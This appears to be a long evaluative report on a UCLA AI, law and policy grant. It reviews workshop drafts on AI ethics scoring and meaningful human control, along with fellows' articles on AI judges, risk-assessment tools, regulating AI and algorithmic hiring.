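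Tool A scores 3 × 4 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 20, and Tool B scores 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 16. With equal weights, Tool B wins by 9 to 8, so the result depends on someone's opinion of what matters most. Tool A wins the first comparison even though rejected applicants have no way to appeal, because good answers on the other questions make up for a terrible one. Requiring a minimum mark on every question would prevent that, but somebody would have to decide where to set it.

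The group knew about much of this. Parson and colleagues noted that the weights were unsettled, and that the group itself warned of false precision and of scores that end a discussion too early. The group still defended the method, arguing that a concrete first attempt gives people something to debate. That defence is fair for a tool used inside a company, but it is weaker once customers or regulators see the score, because a high score would be an even more tempting safe harbour than a completed checklist.

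The method's advantage over the EU list is that it relies on observable practices, since two assessors are more likely to agree on whether a test took place than on whether a system is fair. The two groups never had time to respond to each other. The organisers thought the contrast between them was lucky and showed the value of approaching such uncertain problems from opposing sides.

Others have since built similar tools, including the DCO AI Ethics Evaluator from the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. The evaluator has no connection to the Edmonton draft. Developers and users answer questions about the severity and likelihood of risks in six categories. The results appear on a radar chart, which makes a high risk in one category easier to see than a total would.

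### When human control helps and when it harms

A third group asked why anyone should want "human agency and oversight", the first of the EU's seven requirements. *On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships* (McCoy, Burkell and colleagues, 2019) describes how the group began by asking how to keep people in control of systems in medicine, transport and war. They covered the windows of Amii's boardroom with conditions and threats, then realised that they had not established whether human control was always a good thing.

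"Meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons and has no agreed definition. Roughly, it means that a person contributes to a decision more than superficially. Someone who sets a system's initial parameters and then leaves it to run does not have it, and someone who is "in the loop" may not have it either.

McCoy and colleagues sorted the benefits into performance and responsibility. People can improve performance because they cope better with unusual cases. The Australian government's automated system for calculating welfare debts, known as "robodebt", often overestimated what people owed if their income varied a lot, because its designers had not allowed for such cases. People also make different mistakes from machines, so each can catch some of the other's. This is one reason airliners still have pilots, although autopilots do most of the flying.

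On responsibility, the group argued that people give human decisions a moral weight they do not give a machine's. That is a reason to keep judges in charge of bail and sentencing, even though there is some evidence that algorithms predict reoffending at least as well as experts. There is also a legal reason, because it is unclear under American law who, if anyone, is liable when an autonomous system does harm that nobody intended or could have foreseen.

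Letting people intervene also has real drawbacks. Handing control from a machine to a person is difficult, and pilots who seldom fly by hand can lose the skill. Pausing a fast system for approval can remove the advantage of having it. People may be biased or have motives of their own, and a service such as automated arbitration might be useful because nobody can interfere with it. The group's best example was a junction where self-driving cars pass each other at high speed, which is safe only because each car can predict the others. If any passenger might take the wheel, every car has to allow for it, and the system becomes slower or more dangerous, even if each passenger's decision would have been a good one.

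To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A human reviewer catches 90 of those errors but also wrongly overturns one in every 200 of the 99,900 correct decisions, which adds about 500 errors. The total rises from 100 to about 510. If the reviewer wrongly overturned only one in 2,000, the total would fall to about 60. The severity of the errors matters too, so the reviewer who adds 500 errors may still be worth having if the system's mistakes kill people and the reviewer's only cause delays.

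McCoy and colleagues sensibly concluded that the right balance depends on the setting. An official deciding how much control to require over a surgical robot would learn from the paper which factors to consider, but not how to weigh them, which is the harder problem. The group intended to address that problem in a longer version.

### The other five projects

The navigation group wrote a fictitious press release for Mob.ly, an app that would choose routes to spare drivers mental effort, and the abstract on eScholarship reads like a real product launch. *AI Without Math*, by McCarl, Lobana and von Stackelberg, was the start of a set of teaching materials that would explain machine learning to judges and journalists without mathematical notation. *Siri Humphrey*, by Armstrong, Beretta and colleagues, argued that AI could take over much of a government policy analyst's work of gathering and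 summarising information, but not the personal relationship between an adviser and a minister. *AI & Agency* was a set of short essays on what it means to act for oneself, and on whether people, animals or machines do. The last group asked what it would take for AI to increase liberty and equality, and suggested systems that perform acceptably under many different values instead of maximising one.

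Early navigation apps minimised each driver's travel time, which sent heavy traffic down quiet residential streets that planners had tried to protect. Drawing on the navigation project, Parson and the other organisers thought similar side effects could occur wherever an institution serves unwritten purposes. The US armed forces, for example, exist to defend the country, but they have also given many disadvantaged young people training and a chance to advance. If AI-equipped forces need better-educated recruits, fewer disadvantaged people might get that chance, even if nobody decided to exclude them.

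### After Edmonton

All eight groups planned to continue, and the organisers expected finished work to appear in various outlets. For most projects, only the 2019 version is easy to find. McCoy and colleagues promised their full paper for that autumn, but a bibliographic entry updated in June 2024 still lists the draft. Later work may exist under other titles or within articles that do not mention the institute. eScholarship's *Breakdown by Item for September through December, 2024* shows 117 requests for the *AI & Agency* draft but only eight for the checklist critique.

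The organisers called the event, with small exceptions, a "nearly ideal model" for problems of this kind, and admitted that luck had helped. They wrote this within weeks of the event, just after describing the drafts it produced as half-baked. Their verdict is better evidence of how well strangers worked together for two days than of the quality of the work, though new working relationships were among their goals.

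One of the three, almost certainly Parson given his other grant, ran a similar institute on the governance of geoengineering two weeks later. Amii had advertised the Edmonton meeting as the "inaugural" institute on AI and society, but there is no sign of a second. The pandemic would have made one difficult in the summer of 2020, when the three years of Open Philanthropy's funding were also due to end. CIFAR continued to support smaller meetings in the field. Its *AI & Society Workshops* lists two on AI arms control, the first in Toronto the week before the institute and the second in Santa Monica in January 2020.

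## The fellows' articles on AI in courts and regulation

The fellowships, the grant's main stated use, gave two legal scholars much more time to write than the Edmonton groups, which had a day and a half to produce a draft. Alicia Solow-Niederman held the first fellowship, from 2017 to 2019. She had just graduated from Harvard Law School and had earlier managed projects at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. Elana Zeide, who studies how schools and employers use data about people, held the second.

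UCLA School of Law advertised the two posts in almost identical terms, in *PULSE Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence, Law, and Policy* (2017) and *UCLA PULSE Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence, Law, and Policy 2018-2020* (2018). Each fellow would work with Parson and Re, write papers suitable for law journals or similar outlets, do some teaching and help with events. Each post lasted two years, with a one-year overlap, so the two salaries would have come to about $360,000, less than the original three-year plan implied.

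UCLA Law said the grant would support these fellowships, so it helped pay for what the fellows wrote in that role. The clearest case is Solow-Niederman's (2020) article on regulation, *Administering Artificial Intelligence*. She wrote in her author's note that she drafted it as a PULSE fellow, and she thanked Parson and Re but did not mention Open Philanthropy. The grant very probably also supported an earlier article on courts, Re and Solow-Niederman's (2019) *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, which came out in May 2019, while Re led the project and Solow-Niederman was its fellow.

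### How AI could change what people want from judges

In 2017 an interviewer asked John Roberts, the US Chief Justice, whether he could foresee AI playing a role in judges' decisions. According to *Privatizing Sentencing*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, he answered that AI already played one, and that courts had not yet absorbed how it would change their work.

Lawyers usually ask how to adjust legal rules to a new technology, but Re and Solow-Niederman thought a technology could also change the values people use to judge those rules. They applied this view to two ideals of judging. In equitable justice, a judge uses discretion and moral judgement in the individual case, while in codified justice, officials apply standardised rules routinely. Real legal systems mix the two. Codified justice is older than AI, and American examples include the federal sentencing guidelines and the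 grids officials use to decide disability benefits.

Their argument has five steps:

1. AI can decide huge numbers of cases quickly and consistently, and more cheaply than people can at any level of accuracy the technology can reach.
2. These are the strengths of codified justice. Mercy and moral judgement are harder to program and to measure.
3. Companies that sell AI will advertise its strengths and draw attention to the prejudices and inconsistencies of human judges, many of which are real.
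4. Lawyers, officials and the public will come to care more about consistency and less about discretion.
5. A legal system that cares more about consistency has more reason to use AI, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose two people commit similar burglaries and have the same criminal record, but one has confessed, repaid the victim and started treatment for addiction. A judge sentences that person to 12 months and the other to 24. A program that considers only age, offence and record recommends 18 months for both. Its recommendation is advisory at first, but researchers can now compare every judge with the program, and the 12-month gap looks like inconsistency because the reasons for it are not in the data. Legislators then require judges to justify each departure from the recommendation in writing, and busy judges depart less often. After a few years the program matches most sentences. Remorse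 no longer counts, although nobody decided to exclude it, and hearings start to look like an expensive way to reach the same result.

The fourth step is the least certain because it is a forecast about what people will value, while the first three concern costs and salesmanship, which outsiders can observe. People's values could also shift in the opposite direction. Re and Solow-Niederman, who did not think the shift was inevitable, noted that people often welcome a technology that promises perfect enforcement, then discover that they liked some leniency.

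### Four harms and four responses

Re and Solow-Niederman expected the shift to cause four kinds of harm. Decisions could become incomprehensible to the people they affect. The law could come to depend too heavily on whatever is easy to record, which they called "datafication". An AI judge might not change until somebody agreed on an update, whereas human judges learn, age and retire. The US Supreme Court, for example, seemed to change its outlook after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and again after the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison. Legislators might also rewrite the definitions of crimes to suit the software. Some definitions of murder depend on whether the killer had a "malignant heart", and a legislature could replace that moral question with something easier to measure.

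The third harm was disillusionment. If AI made the flaws of human judges more obvious, people might lose faith in courts, and the job of judge might attract different and less independent people. Re and Solow-Niederman conceded that some disillusionment could be healthy if it led to reform. The last harm was alienation, in which ordinary people would stop taking part in the law. Few people enjoy jury service, but it teaches jurors how the law works and gives them some power over it.

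They considered four responses and found problems with each:

- **Experiments:** courts could try AI in minor cases, with the parties' consent and a fixed end date. Trial and error is much harder to justify when someone's liberty is at stake.
- **Programming discretion into the AI:** this might not be technically possible, and people might not accept the result as mercy.
- **Dividing the work:** AI could establish some facts while a person applied the law to them, or legislators could keep AI out of criminal cases. The pressure to save money could still shrink the human share over time.
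- **Shaping the market:** courts could buy only from non-profit developers, or the government could build its own software. Legislators could also give independent ethicists a formal role in choosing it.

They wanted to combine all four but thought the last was the most promising. They preferred lasting institutions with a duty to protect existing values because detailed rules would soon be out of date, and judges applying flexible standards would feel the same pressure towards codified justice. Parson later made a similar case in "Max" for AI designed for public purposes. But governments also like cheap, fast decisions, especially when courts have a backlog. The proposal therefore depends on letting someone who isn't also responsible for clearing that backlog choose the software.

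### Reviews and objections

Michael Madison reviewed the article in January 2020 for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend work they like, so its reviews are normally positive. He praised the article's clarity and practicality, but also wrote that "little of the material is fully novel" and pointed to earlier work by Ian Kerr, Carissima Mathen and Rebecca Crootof.

Madison added the example of video evidence in football, which generally settles whether a goal was scored but is only advisory on penalties and sendings-off, where fans expect a sense of fairness as well as accuracy. Re and Solow-Niederman described this kind of division of labour, and Madison thought it might still shift refereeing towards codified justice.

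Eugene Volokh, a UCLA colleague, took a much more favourable view of AI judges in his early 2019 essay *Chief Justice Robots*. He thanked Re for the conversation that helped prompt the essay, and Parson and Solow-Niederman for their comments. Volokh argued that people should judge an AI by its results and ignore how it reaches them. In his test, the software and perhaps ten average professionals would do the same tasks, and a panel of experts would mark the work without knowing whose it was. The software would pass if it did at least as well as the average professional. AI judges would be tested on how persuasive their written opinions were. If an AI's draft opinions consistently persuaded judges, Volokh saw little reason in principle not to let it decide cases, as long as people could not hack it or exploit its glitches.

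Volokh's test addresses the objection that a machine cannot show mercy, because a panel could find a merciful opinion persuasive. It is a weaker response to Re and Solow-Niederman, who worried that AI would gradually change what people considered a good decision, because the views of the experts on the panel would change too.

In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, Crootof (2019) objected to the division of labour between people and AI. She argued that people working with AI may trust it too much or too little, and that rules become harder to change once programmers have turned them into code. She also thought an ideal AI judge was infeasible without a breakthrough in machine intelligence, because applying even simple laws takes judgement about context. Language models have since weakened parts of this argument. They can read a new statute or precedent without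 anyone translating it into code, and they can take account of a letter of apology that a 2019 risk score would have missed. That also makes datafication less of a worry, but uniformity remains a concern because one model could decide thousands of cases in the same way.

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, quoted Re and Solow-Niederman's list of harms in an interview with Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog. He expected machines to handle easy cases and people to handle hard ones, as already happened when social media companies removed posts. He doubted that AI would soon replace most judges, partly because people care about how a court reaches a decision as well as its accuracy.

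### The prediction against recent evidence

Arbitration, in which parties pay a private decision-maker instead of going to court, is good evidence for the first three steps. The American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator that would start in November 2025 with construction disputes decided on documents alone. According to McKinsey, which helped develop it, the system breaks claims into their arguments and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator checks its work. McKinsey's *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI* lists the aims as decisions at least 20% faster, savings starting at 35% and eventually ten times the caseload.

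Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, advertised their rival AI arbitrator, Arbitrus, as predictable, efficient and as good as human arbitrators. They charge a flat $10,000 for a dispute that they say would otherwise cost $100,000, and they expect private AI arbitration to gradually outcompete public courts. Their pitch is very close to the one Re and Solow-Niederman predicted. But businesses in a contract dispute already care a lot about cost and speed, so their interest in AI is little evidence that anyone's values have changed. Re and Solow-Niederman expected the greatest impact in areas such as criminal justice and appeals.

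Judges in criminal courts have kept more of their discretion than the theory might suggest. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), Esthappan interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts about scores that estimate a defendant's risk. In pretrial hearings, the judges used the scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, which helped them cope with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. They valued the appearance of impartiality, as Re and Solow-Niederman expected, but used it to defend their discretion. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes judges' resistance to a tool for predicting reoffending and argues that such tools use up resources without any demonstrated benefit in practice.

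There is less evidence from appeals. According to Kieffaber (2026), one of the makers of Arbitrus, Judge Newsom of a federal appeals court suggested in 2024 that lawyers who care about the ordinary meaning of legal texts should consider whether and how language models could help. He wrote this in a separate opinion that does not bind other judges, and his suggestion leaves the decision with the judge.

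The pressure to use AI may grow in any case. The Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, predicted that AI would make it easier for people to bring claims, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. More claims would give courts another reason to automate. Buckland (2025), a former British justice secretary, wrote in *The Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology* that the justice system had neither time nor choice in dealing with AI. These developments fit the theory, but they would also occur if AI got cheaper and everyone's idea of justice stayed the same. To test the fourth step, researchers would need to track whether people who deal with AI decisions come to value discretion less.

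### Why a new agency might not be enough

In *Administering Artificial Intelligence*, Solow-Niederman turned from governments' use of AI in making decisions to their attempts to regulate it. She argued that AI was hard for ordinary agencies to regulate because it develops quickly, is complex and behaves unpredictably. It was harder still because large private companies had most of the expertise and money. She thought agencies that each covered one industry would reach their limits, and she doubted that a new agency for all algorithms would be a lasting solution.

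One popular proposal was a regulator for algorithms modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires companies to show that a new drug is safe and effective for a specific use before they can sell it. In the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy's interview *Holding Algorithms Accountable* (2020), Solow-Niederman called the comparison tempting but thought it failed as a general solution. A long review adds relatively little delay to a drug that takes years to develop, but it would slow algorithms far more because they can develop much faster. Her objection is weaker for the few most dangerous systems, where people might want that delay.

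She also argued that apparently technical choices can regulate people's behaviour without any legislator voting on them. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime. Developers of risk-assessment tools cannot measure this directly, so they often use rearrest instead. Suppose 20% of defendants from each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but police catch half of the reoffenders in the first and a quarter in the second. The rearrest rates will be 10% and 5%, and a tool trained on them will rate defendants from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky.

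She had worked on a real case with two co-authors. In 2018 California passed a law, SB 10, to replace money bail partly with risk scores. Solow-Niederman, Choi and Van den Broeck (2019), in *The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment*, looked at the tension between a single state-wide standard of fairness and tools suited to local conditions. One problem they discussed was Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses when someone splits the data up. In this invented example, the figures show harmless defendants whom a tool wrongly rates as high-risk:

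| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| County 1 | 90 of 900 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| County 2 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Both counties | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |

The tool treats the two groups alike within each county, yet across the state it wrongly flags Group B more than twice as often as the other group. An official who looked only at the state-wide figures might order a change that makes the tool treat the groups differently within each county. A person has to decide which comparison matters, because software can't. California never fully tested the law, because voters rejected it in a referendum in November 2020.

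Solow-Niederman proposed regulating the data that developers need to build AI, instead of dealing only with the consequences of what AI produces. She hoped this would give the public a say before private companies became the main rule-makers. The idea suits systems like bail tools, where a regulator can ask whose arrests are in the records. It is harder to apply to today's general-purpose models, because developers train them on enormous and varied collections of text, and their risks also depend on computing power and later training. The European Union has since given regulators powers over the models themselves. The article also partly conflicts with Parson's earlier hope that expert bodies could keep up by adjusting their rules, because Solow-Niederman doubted that they would have the expertise.

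### Zeide's work on education and jobs

Zeide's best-documented work from the fellowship is "Robot Teaching, Pedagogy, and Policy", a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. It covers AI in education and "personalised learning", in which software adapts lessons to each student. Kronk (2019) reported on the chapter that August and named Zeide as UCLA's PULSE fellow. Zeide had briefed the Edmonton participants on related software a month before that report. This subject was closer to current products than the large-scale effects in the job advertisement were.

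After leaving UCLA, Zeide made a broader argument in *The Silicon Ceiling* (2023) that a few companies increasingly control access to education and jobs through similar data and criteria. If five employers each independently reject half of all applicants, an average applicant has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of being rejected by all five. If all five use the same software with the same cut-off, the chance is 50%. Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes.

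Targeted advertisements and recommendations influence who hears about a job, so a person may lose an opportunity without being rejected or even knowing it existed. Zeide argued that laws aimed at individual decisions do not address this problem, and called for structural reform. Her article may have developed from her thinking at UCLA, but there is no evidence that the grant paid for it.

### Later careers and influence

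All three moved to other universities. Re left for the University of Virginia in 2020. Solow-Niederman clerked for a federal judge, then taught at Harvard and Iowa, and became an associate professor at George Washington University in August 2023. Zeide joined the University of Nebraska.

Solow-Niederman's curriculum vitae is the best record of who used her work. A New York City Bar working group cited *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* in a June 2024 report on AI in the state's courts. Her most visible influence on policy came from her 2022 article "Information Privacy and the Inference Economy". The Federal Trade Commission cited it that year in a notice about possible rules on commercial surveillance, and witnesses cited it in testimony to the US Senate in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI also consulted her in August 2023 about regulating its most advanced models.

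The fellowship gave Solow-Niederman her first academic post after law school and two years to publish. This probably helped her career, though it is much harder to say how much because she already had a Harvard degree and experience in technology policy. She has remained interested in private power over AI. In *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (2024), she argued that private lawsuits were already regulating AI by settling which harms count and who can seek redress, and that most people overlooked this role.
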